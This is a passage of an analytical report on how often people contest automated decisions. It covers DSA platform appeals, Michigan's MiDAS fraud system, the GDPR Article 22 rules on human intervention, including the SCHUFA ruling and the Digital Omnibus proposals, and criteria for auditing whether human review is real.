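Over about two years, users contested 165 million decisions through online platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on a personal blog, Maynard tallied the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome and a reversal rate of 39.1%. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, receives weaker complaints or reviews them more strictly, and the totals are consistent with any of these explanations.

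A request rate is harder to calculate. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million moderation decisions by the eight largest social platforms in the same half-year. The four platforms with the most complaints received about 38 million of them, or roughly 6 for every 100 decisions by all eight. The figure is crude because some complaints concern earlier decisions, and others come from people who reported a post that the platform then left up. Trujillo and colleagues also found problems with consistency and completeness in every platform's reporting.

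TikTok reports that 97.6% of its automated decisions later proved accurate, which implies an error rate of 2.4%. But it received 15.4 million complaints and reversed its decision in 46.2% of them. That is about 7.1 million reversals, equal to more than 6% of the 112 million removals. This looks like the contradiction Agarwal and colleagues propose to search for, but the accuracy figure could still be right, because TikTok's complaints can also concern suspended accounts, restricted posts and reports it rejected. To settle the question, TikTok would have to publish how many of those 112 million removals it later reversed on the original evidence.

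### Taking a dispute outside the platform

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the DSA, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard wonders whether this is because stronger cases go further or because platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions.

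Much of the 85.5% may come from cases decided for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, issued about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, it found for the user by default, mostly because the platform had not sent the content in dispute. Where it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. Including the default decisions would raise that to 88%, although nobody had examined whether the platform was right in those cases.

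The Berlin-based body User Rights has a similar problem. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder and Russo, who work for User Rights, and their colleagues report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. These decisions are not binding, so winning does not guarantee a remedy. By User Rights' count, content ended up as it had recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms.

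The DSA figures include evidence on wrongly favourable decisions, which benefit appeals rarely provide. Someone who writes a hateful post has no reason to complain when the platform leaves it up, but the person who reported it does, and the DSA lets that person seek a review. Among the cases it examined, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 63% of those where the platform had left a post up and 52% of those where it had removed one. Review on request can therefore find mistakes in one person's favour if the law lets someone who loses out from them ask for it. This works for public posts because other people can see them, but they can't see a benefit claim or a loan.

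### Why appeals did not stop MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud, and the accusations continued even though most people who appealed won. In October 2013, the agency started running new claims through the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by August 2015. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS ran for nearly two years without active human oversight, and that it often accused people based on incomplete information because of a fault in importing data. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that, as a state lawyer disclosed in court, the agency also used MiDAS to search for fraud in claims going back another six years.

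The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 22,427 of the cases flagged by MiDAS and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This is the best-known figure about MiDAS, but it doesn't describe all the accusations. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, partway through a review of about 28,000 cases, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year.

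In August 2017, the Michigan agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017). This is the most useful result because few agencies ever find out how many errors they have made among people who didn't ask for a review.

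Some people never had a fair chance to ask for review. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the state's unemployment agency failed to give accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. Theresa Martin, a claimant who later cleared her name, told Northern Express that she "pretty much got a bill in the mail" for almost $9,000.

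Better notices would have helped people like Martin, but they would not have fixed the data import, because an appeal settles only one person's case. The agency's fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of the appeals people filed, which should have been a clear warning about the software. MiDAS nevertheless kept generating accusations, and the tens of thousands of people who had not appealed got their cases reopened only when the agency reviewed the files itself.

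The reversal rate on appeal is a poor guide to how many unappealed decisions were wrong. Appeals succeeded 92% of the time in Michigan and more than 80% of the time in Medicare Advantage, but the later checks found that 70% of Michigan's unappealed penalties were wrong, compared with 13% of the insurers' denials.

### Who asks

Medicare Advantage insurers report appeals by contract, not by patient, so the figures cannot show whether people with less money or education appeal less often. The platforms' complaint totals have the same limitation. The available evidence concerns the stakes, the insurer, the language and the form.

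People appeal more often when more is at stake, as the request formula predicts. In 2023, Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital. The request rates were 18%, 31% and 36%, respectively. Patients in long-term care hospitals usually have several serious conditions, so being very ill does not necessarily keep people from appealing. But their doctors and hospitals can appeal for them, and a sick person who has to contest a benefit refusal alone may not manage it.

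Request rates also vary widely by insurer. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of denials by CVS Health but 1.6% of those by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals. The insurers cover different patients and require approval for different treatments, so the gap does not measure how easy each insurer makes it to appeal.

Language could be a barrier at Appeals Centre Europe, which accepts disputes about content in most EU languages but offers its forms in only seven. The forms are not available in Lithuanian, Greek or Slovak, but Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. This suggests that the missing languages do not stop everyone, though the figures don't show whether they stop people who speak no other language. Organisations can also submit disputes and may account for part of the total.

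The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process is less effective because it does not let users give explanations or supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. This restriction would matter most for errors that only the user can explain, such as when software classifies a joke as a serious statement.

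The DSA also allows platforms to suspend users who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints, and Maynard counts about 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in the second half of 2025. Suspensions save reviewers' time, but they may discourage people who are unsure whether their complaint is justified.

None of these figures comes from an experiment that changed only the notice or the form. Michigan's experience shows that very poor notices prevent appeals, but not how many more people would ask for review if an agency made an adequate letter clearer. An agency could find out by sending the old letter to a random half of the people it refuses and a clearer letter to the rest.

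An agency testing a clearer decision letter would have to judge the result by the number of errors corrected, not by the reversal rate. Suppose it sends each letter to 1,000 people. The old letter leads to 100 requests and 60 reversals, and the new one to 150 requests and 85 reversals. With the new letter, the agency corrects 25 more decisions, even though the reversal rate falls from 60% to 57%. It also does 50 more reviews, which at €20 each works out to €40 for every additional correction.

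## What GDPR Article 22 requires before a decision and what it leaves to a request

Many people never ask for a review, so it matters whether the law requires an organisation to involve a human without a request. Article 22(1) of the GDPR requires human involvement in certain decisions, whether or not the affected person asks for it. Article 22(3) covers different decisions and lets the person request human involvement, so the article never requires both kinds of review in the same case.

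### The three conditions in paragraph 1

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions that must all hold for the right to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an agency refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the GDPR, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most targeted advertising has too small an effect to qualify.

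A warning about someone may have a significant effect before anyone acts on it. In 2020 the Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, software the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the court found that submitting a risk report about people and entering it in a register significantly affected their private lives. The court was applying the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and left open whether SyRI met the GDPR's definition of automated decision-making, so the ruling is only indirect evidence of what Article 22 covers.

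Paragraph 1 covers automatic awards as well as refusals, because its wording doesn't exclude them and an award changes the recipient's rights as much as a refusal does. It therefore also covers wrongly favourable decisions, which the recipient has no reason to dispute.

An organisation has to offer a review on request only if the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee takes a real part in the decision before it takes effect, the decision falls outside Article 22. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, "a token review" does not count, and a company that misjudges the difference can face a large fine, such as Uber's €825 million fine over automated decisions. A company may also use software to profile someone without breaching paragraph 1, provided that a human uses the profile as one aid to a decision.

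The affected person may never find out about this employee because, as Lazcoz and de Hert point out, individuals have no right to be told about the human who took part or to have access to them. If a lender's staff help decide every refusal, Article 22 gives a rejected applicant no right to human review, even if the employee made the mistake. The applicant can still use other GDPR rights, such as the right to have a wrong income figure corrected, but a correction does not oblige the lender to reconsider the loan.

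### The exceptions and what each one requires

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the authorities' guidelines, "necessary" has a narrow meaning, so an organisation cannot rely on the contract exception if another effective method would intrude less on people's privacy. In their example, the exception may apply to an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first using software to sift the applications.

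Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide safeguards, including at least the affected person's right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions authorised by law, whose safeguards depend on the authorising law.

| Basis for the decision | Human needed before the decision, without a request | Human available on request |
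|---|---|---|
| No exception applies | Yes | Not under Article 22 |
| Necessary for a contract | No | Yes, under Article 22(3) |
| Explicit consent | No | Yes, under Article 22(3) |
| Authorised by law | No | Depends on the authorising law |

The last row matters most for public benefits and taxes, because agencies usually act under a law rather than a contract or consent. As a safeguard, Finland lets an authority automate a decision about a person only if that person can seek full correction from the authority. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the GDPR does not specify which safeguards are "suitable" here, and that member states have taken different approaches. A country might argue from the wording alone that regular random checks by officials are enough, even if the people affected have no right to request a check.

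Recital 71 weakens that argument because it recommends human intervention and a chance to challenge the decision "in any case", which includes decisions authorised by law. But recitals only help to interpret the binding articles, and the drafters left such decisions out of paragraph 3. Someone refused a benefit should therefore look first at the national law, and use the recital to argue that the law's safeguards are too weak.

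A company can rely on an exception only if it provides the safeguards. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million. It found, among other things, that Foodinho had relied on the contract exception to manage its riders by algorithm without providing the safeguards paragraph 3 requires. Without them, the exception does not cover decisions about any rider, including those who would never have asked for a review.

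Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use such data only if suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. An insurer that wants software to use medical histories to decide applications therefore cannot rely on the contract exception alone. An agency that wants to automate disability benefit decisions will usually need a law that meets the public-interest test.

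### Using the safeguards separately

The more natural reading of Article 22(3) is that the controller must offer all three safeguards and the person may choose among them, since each can be useful alone. But the article joins them with "and", which could mean that they form a single procedure in which a human steps in, hears the person and rules on the objection.

An applicant who forgot to send a bank statement can explain why it is missing without claiming that the software made a mistake. Someone who contests a decision claims that it is wrong and tries to have it changed. A request for human intervention may need no argument, which helps people who suspect an error but cannot identify it. The right would be of little use against an opaque system if a refused borrower had to say what the software got wrong before anyone would review the case.

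It is less clear whether a human has to rule on a challenge, because Article 22(3) does not specify who must. EU legislators can be explicit about this when they want to be, as in the Digital Services Act, which prohibits platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means. One could also argue that the GDPR would not need to list human intervention separately if every challenge already included it.

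If a lender's software rules on an applicant's challenge without human help, that ruling is another solely automated decision with a significant effect. It therefore needs an exception too, and under the contract exception the applicant can then ask for human intervention. A lender could probably use software to handle simple challenges first, as long as applicants can still reach a person. If someone typed an income of €2,800 instead of €28,000, correcting the figure and rerunning the model may be the quickest remedy. But a rerun cannot resolve an argument that the lender should have counted a disability pension as income. An applicant who wants a person to consider such an argument should ask for human intervention explicitly, because the lender could use software to answer a letter that only contests the decision.

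Article 12 of the GDPR normally requires the controller to handle these requests free of charge and respond within one month, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. The GDPR sets no deadline for making a request, but it also doesn't suspend the decision while the request is pending. If a company's software closes a customer's account, the customer may be without it for the whole month.

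The GDPR also does not specify when a challenge must succeed. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, Article 22(3) is a procedural standard. Only the affected person has the right to challenge a decision, so a family that software wrongly passed over for a council flat could not use Article 22(3) to have the successful family's award reviewed.

### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 restricted the use of automated processing in decisions that assessed human behaviour. Courts could not base such decisions on automated processing, and administrative bodies and private parties could not base them solely on an automated profile of the person. The 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to the whole EU. Its Article 15 required member states to give people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated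 aspects of them such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

The old Article 15 gave people less to ask for than Article 22 does. It allowed automated decisions about contracts if the person got what they had requested, or if there were suitable protections, such as a chance to give their point of view. It did not mention human intervention. The exemption for satisfied requests resembles Finland's exemption for approvals, and Article 22 has no equivalent.

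According to Lazcoz and de Hert, Article 15 was rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to circumvent, and some writers called it a second-class right. Its wording helps to explain why, since it applied only when software evaluated personal characteristics, and a company could avoid it by having an employee sign off on the software's result. To use the right, the affected person also needed to know how the company had reached the decision, which a refusal letter seldom revealed.

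The GDPR removed the requirement that the software evaluate personal characteristics and added the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. It also allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights under the regulation. The weakness around the word "solely" remained. Lazcoz and de Hert still described Article 22 in 2022 as an unenforceable second-class right, and the legal scholar Maja Brkan has compared its exceptions to the holes in Swiss cheese.

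In the preparatory work for the 1995 Directive, Lazcoz and de Hert also found two reasons for human intervention: to let people contest decisions about them and to keep organisations responsible for the decisions they make. The first reason supports a right to ask for human intervention, while the second supports having a human take part without a request, since an organisation is responsible for a wrong decision even if nobody complains.

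### A prohibition or a right to object

Lawyers long disagreed about whether an organisation must comply with Article 22(1) from the start or only after the affected person objects. The EU's data protection authorities treated the paragraph as a prohibition in guidelines they adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Most legal scholars agreed, but Luca Tosoni argued in a 2021 article, *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions*, that the paragraph creates a right that the person must invoke.

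The wording and placement of Article 22 give some support to Tosoni's reading. Paragraph 1 refers to a "right", and the article is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject, just after the right to object to data processing. People normally exercise rights by invoking them. This reading would also let organisations automate decisions that nobody objects to, while anyone who did object could insist on human involvement.

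The structure of the article supports a prohibition more strongly. If paragraph 1 applied only after an objection, a person facing a decision outside the exceptions would have to object to get a human decision, and a person within the contract exception would have to use paragraph 3 to get human intervention. Both would get a human by asking, so it would make little difference whether an exception applied. The exceptions have a clear purpose only if organisations may not automate the decision without one. Recital 71 also fits this reading, because it lists the circumstances in which such decisions "should be allowed".

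In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union held on 7 December 2023 that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, and that a person does not have to invoke a breach individually. District courts in The Hague and Amsterdam had already read it as a prohibition. The dispute over this reading is settled in practice unless legislators change the text.

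Whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or only a right to object makes a large difference to people who never complain. Suppose a company issues 1,000 automatic refusals that no exception covers, and 11.5% of the people refused object, which is the share of denials appealed in Medicare Advantage. If Article 22(1) were only a right to object, the company would have to involve a human in 115 cases and could let the other 885 stand. Because it is a prohibition, all 1,000 refusals are unlawful from the start, and the company should have involved a human in each one.

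However, a prohibition puts a human in front of those 885 files only if the company obeys it or a regulator or court enforces it. Regulators can investigate without a complaint, but the history of Article 15 suggests they may not do so often. The advantage of a prohibition is that it gives them grounds to act even when nobody has objected, including against unlawful automatic approvals.

The prohibition also doesn't protect people who don't ask for human review when an exception applies. If the contract exception covers the 1,000 refusals and the company provides the safeguards, the 885 people who don't ask have no right to human review under either reading. The breadth of the exceptions therefore matters more now than the old dispute over which reading is correct.

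### When a score is itself the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA about her data. It told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

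The Court rejected that division of labour and held that a credit bureau's automated score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender or other client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

Without this ruling, an applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company. The bureau would have denied making a decision, and the lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it. An employee at the lender might also have signed the refusal, which would have made it look as if a person had made the decision. The ruling lets the applicant go to the bureau, which holds the data and knows how it calculated the score.

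That may also make asking more worthwhile. If an applicant's credit file contains someone else's unpaid bill, correcting the bureau's file and score could help with every later application, while persuading one lender to overlook the bill helps with only one loan.

The applicant still has to find out which bureau supplied the score and how heavily the lender relied on it, which only the lender knows. One lender might refuse nearly everyone who scores below a certain limit, while another treats the same score as one fact among many. The score would be a decision in the first case but not in the second, even though the bureau calculated it the same way. A bureau that doubts whether it has to respond can point to its clients' practices, which an applicant can hardly check without help from a regulator or a court.

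It is also unclear after SCHUFA which exception a credit bureau can use. A bureau usually has no contract with the people it scores, and they may never have given it explicit consent. The Court left the German court to decide whether a provision of German law authorised the scoring, but seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law. If a valid law authorises the scoring, the person's right to human intervention depends on that law and not on Article 22(3). The bureau would then be responsible under the ruling, but the ruling would not settle how an applicant can get a human to look at the score.

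### What explanation the person can demand

The GDPR requires organisations to give some information about automated decisions without being asked and some on request. Under Articles 13 and 14, they must disclose that they use solely automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. They usually put this in a privacy notice, which few people will remember when a refusal arrives months later. Article 15 lets a person request the same kind of information about the data an organisation holds on them. According to Rijo, most people discover through this right of access that an automated decision was made.

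The Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires in its judgment of 27 February 2025 on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the company's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. She spent years trying to learn why. Few people would go to that trouble over a phone contract, which is one reason the courts seldom see small automated refusals.

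The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough because most people could not use it, and a detailed description of every step is too long. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

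A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to submit the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. SCHUFA had made that choice itself when it dealt with the loan applicant. The new procedure gives the applicant a neutral decision-maker but adds another step at which people may give up.

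The Court linked the explanation to the safeguards in Article 22(3), because people need to understand a decision before they can effectively express their view on it or contest it. But the person may have to request the explanation and the review separately, and the company can take a month to answer the request for an explanation.

Courts have started to apply the judgment. On 28 May 2025, an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to provide the required information within four weeks. But the explanation is guaranteed only for decisions under Article 22. An organisation that has an employee take part before the decision may avoid both the duty to offer human intervention on request and the duty to explain the software's logic. That gives organisations a reason to overstate the employee's role.

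### The Commission's proposal to rewrite the article

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would change several EU digital laws, including the GDPR. It would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22, which now begin with a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The new text would begin by stating that such decisions may rest solely on automated processing only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording.

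In its position paper, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The practical difference is smaller than that suggests, since "only where" still prohibits every decision that meets none of the conditions. The new wording would even have removed the word "right" from the paragraph, and with it the main textual argument for Tosoni's view. But courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and might interpret the conditions of a permission more broadly.

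The change to the contract exception is more important. Under the Commission's text, a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Proposed recital 38 adds that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also make. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should choose the least intrusive one.

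Under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation considers whether any other effective method, which could include a human decision, would be less intrusive. Under the Commission's recital, it instead compares automated methods with each other. A bank could do this by choosing the model that uses the least data, without considering whether its staff could have decided the applications.

There is a reasonable argument for clarifying the word "necessary". Bank employees decided on loans long before software did, so if "necessary" meant that no human could make the decision, the contract exception would cover almost nothing. The Commission argued that its wording would give organisations greater legal certainty. It also said that the Omnibus as a whole was not intended to weaken protections, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*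 (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June.

EDRi answers that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The first objection is convincing, because a wider contract exception moves decisions from the first row of the table above to the second. Suppose a bank's staff now take part in 10,000 refusals a year, and the new wording allows the bank to automate them all. If 11.5% of the applicants ask for human intervention, staff will review 1,150 cases and nobody will review the other 8,850.

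Whether this is worse depends partly on how well staff had been reviewing files. An employee who rushes through 10,000 files may correct few errors, and might do better with 1,150 files and a letter from each applicant. But only people who ask would benefit. Those who don't recognise an error, or who find asking too burdensome, would lose the only human involvement they had.

The Omnibus would also change the right of access, which people need to find out why they were refused. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A rejected borrower who asks for the bureau's reasoning in order to get a loan could be refused or charged under this rule, since getting a loan is arguably a different purpose. The Council's June draft is safer for someone honestly trying to contest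 a decision, because it refers to an abusive intention instead and requires the organisation to show it.

### The Council's version

The Council, which represents the member states, first moved to drop the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that the Council's draft of 20 February appeared to remove the changes to the article's structure. The change returned in a weaker form in April.

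The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the April draft, presents the draft as a compromise that several member states had asked for. The draft keeps the prohibition, the reference to a right and the wording of the three exceptions. Only recital 38 clarifies that a decision can qualify for the contract exception even if a human could have made it. In June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) reported no further changes to the article or the recital.

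The Council presidency, which chairs the negotiations among member states, explained its caution in general terms, arguing that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles and that larger changes could create legal uncertainty. Many governments had also complained that the Commission had not assessed the likely impact of its proposals. The presidency's June list of GDPR simplification measures does not include Article 22, which suggests that it considered the remaining change minor.

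Supporters of deeper reform see the move to recitals as a weakness. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that much of what was left of several GDPR reforms had ended up in recitals and regulators' guidance, which lack the force of binding text. For Article 22, that weaker force is also the main protection for people who never ask for human review. A court could use the recital to reject an extremely strict reading of "necessary" but still ask whether a bank had a good reason to leave humans out.

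The June draft mandate also rearranges the article, with the prohibition and its exceptions in paragraph 1, the safeguards in paragraph 2 and the limits on sensitive data in paragraph 3. This corrects an error in the Commission's proposal, which would have left the safeguards referring to exceptions in a paragraph 2 that no longer existed. The safeguards keep their wording, so the June draft does not settle whether a human has to rule on a challenge. For decisions authorised by law, the authorising law still sets the safeguards.

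In late June, Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from AAVIT, an industry association that welcomed the delay. Ambassadors examined another compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then approved a mandate on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German objections it describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not automated decisions.

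The approved text is Council document ST 14756/26. According to Rijo (2026), *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, the last changes before the vote were stronger protection for trade secrets and a future Commission report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. Neither concerns Article 22, so the spring compromise probably survived in the mandate. Ireland's foreign affairs and trade minister, Helen McEntee, defended the package as a way to simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

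### What happens next in Parliament

The mandate does not change the law. The Council has to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, and those talks can begin only after Parliament adopts its own position. Rudl reported in October that Parliament's position was expected in February 2027. The EU's heads of government had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, so the Digital Omnibus would miss that deadline.

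Parliament's position on Article 22 is still uncertain. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on the Digital Omnibus package. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy group noyb classified 248 of the amendments from the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, as weakening privacy. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October.

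If Parliament backs the Commission's wording on contracts, the negotiators will have to choose between a binding rule and a recital. Until a new text takes effect, organisations in the EU have to follow the current Article 22, including the prohibition the Court confirmed in SCHUFA. The United Kingdom has already replaced its version with more permissive rules.

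## What counts as real human involvement

An employee who approves whatever the software proposes does not provide the human involvement that Article 22 requires before a decision, or the human intervention that a person can request afterwards. A lender that relies on such an employee to review loan refusals is still making solely automated decisions, which are unlawful unless an exception applies. An applicant who requests human intervention and gets the same employee has not received the intervention that paragraph 3 guarantees.

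The GDPR does not define human involvement. The data protection authorities gave a short definition in their 2018 guidelines, which the Spanish authority's guidance page, AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, quotes and expands. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the Dutch authority drew up for a public consultation, gives a much longer list of points. The list is mainly for organisations that want a human to take part before the decision, but the authority notes that the same points matter when someone requests intervention under Article 22(3).

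### The criteria and how to check them

Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for instance by having someone routinely apply software-generated profiles without influencing the result. The Spanish and Dutch authorities also consider whether the reviewer has enough time and independence.

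Authority means that the reviewer can change the outcome. In an example from AEPD, a judge decides on an inmate's parole with the help of a software prediction of reoffending. The prison officer who has to carry out the decision can't change it or the prediction, so the officer's part does not count as human involvement. Formal authority may not be enough. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who sees at once that an automatic warning about an underperforming employee concerns the wrong person, but who has never received instructions for changing the system. A regulator could check authority by asking a reviewer to reverse a test decision from start to finish and noting every extra approval the reviewer needs.

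A competent reviewer could make the decision without the software and knows roughly how it reaches its results. For a medical diagnosis, the Spanish authority expects a professional in the relevant specialty. The Dutch authority accepts that one person may not be able to master both the medicine and the model, and suggests that a team share the work. To check competence, an organisation can ask reviewers which inputs matter most and how often the software is wrong. It can also have them decide some cases before they see the software's answer. If a reviewer often disagrees with the software, someone still has to find out which was right.

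The relevant data can include facts the software never had. In examples from the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, software treats a payment as suspicious because of a misplaced comma, or draws the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. A human would quickly recognise the typing error but might have to contact the person about the address. The authority warns that if reviewers have no room to decide which facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated. An auditor could read a sample of reviews and count how many mention a fact that was not in the software's input. A low count would be worrying in a benefits office where applicants often send extra documents, but it would not prove that the reviews were poor, since the input is sometimes complete.

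Time is the easiest criterion to check. AEPD gives the example of someone who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which would mean reading 21 pages a minute. An auditor can make the same calculation for any office from its staffing and case numbers. The reviewer must also be able to act before the decision takes effect. If software turns someone away from a flight, the plane may leave before anyone reviews the case.

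Independence is harder to observe because the pressure on reviewers may be informal. The Spanish authority mentions limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, and reluctance to question a system the organisation has invested in. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a firm that assesses claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Staff at the Polish employment offices seldom made corrections. According to the Dutch authority, a handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check their corrections and they would have to "explain themselves".

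An auditor could check reviewers' independence by reading their targets and training materials, and by comparing what happens to staff who often overrule the software with what happens to those who never do. But monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the software, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out. An organisation can reduce that risk by checking confirmations as closely as reversals, so that agreeing with the software is not the safe option.

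An organisation can meet all these criteria and still carry out poor reviews, as the mammography experiments showed. Anyone assessing the reviews therefore needs to check their results as well as the working conditions.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

The obvious figure to look at is the override rate, the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends tracking it, but only as a starting point for further investigation. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

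override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

Suppose one agency's software is wrong in 1% of cases and its reviewers correct every error. Another agency's software is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewers correct a tenth of the errors. If the reviewers overturn no correct decisions, both agencies have an override rate of 1%. But the first agency sends out no wrong decisions, while the second sends out nine for every hundred cases.

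A reviewer who overrides nothing over a short period may still have missed no errors. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that 100 cases in a row contain no errors. For 1,000 cases, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000, so a reviewer who has approved 1,000 decisions in a row has almost certainly missed at least one error. But this conclusion requires knowing the software's error rate, which can't be worked out from the override rate. A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors either, because it may come from f, as the hiring and lending experiment showed.

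The Dutch authority suggests measuring d directly by planting errors, as X-ray screening does with fictional threats, and calls this "mystery shopping". If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, d is about 70%, though with so few files the true figure could be from about 55% to 80%. The planted errors should include wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals, since a reviewer may be good at spotting only one kind. They also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because catching an obvious error, such as an income of €2 million on a benefit claim, would show only that the reviewer was paying some attention.

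### The drivers Uber dismissed for suspected fraud

The Amsterdam courts had to decide whether Uber's staff had taken a real part in dismissing four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told each driver that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

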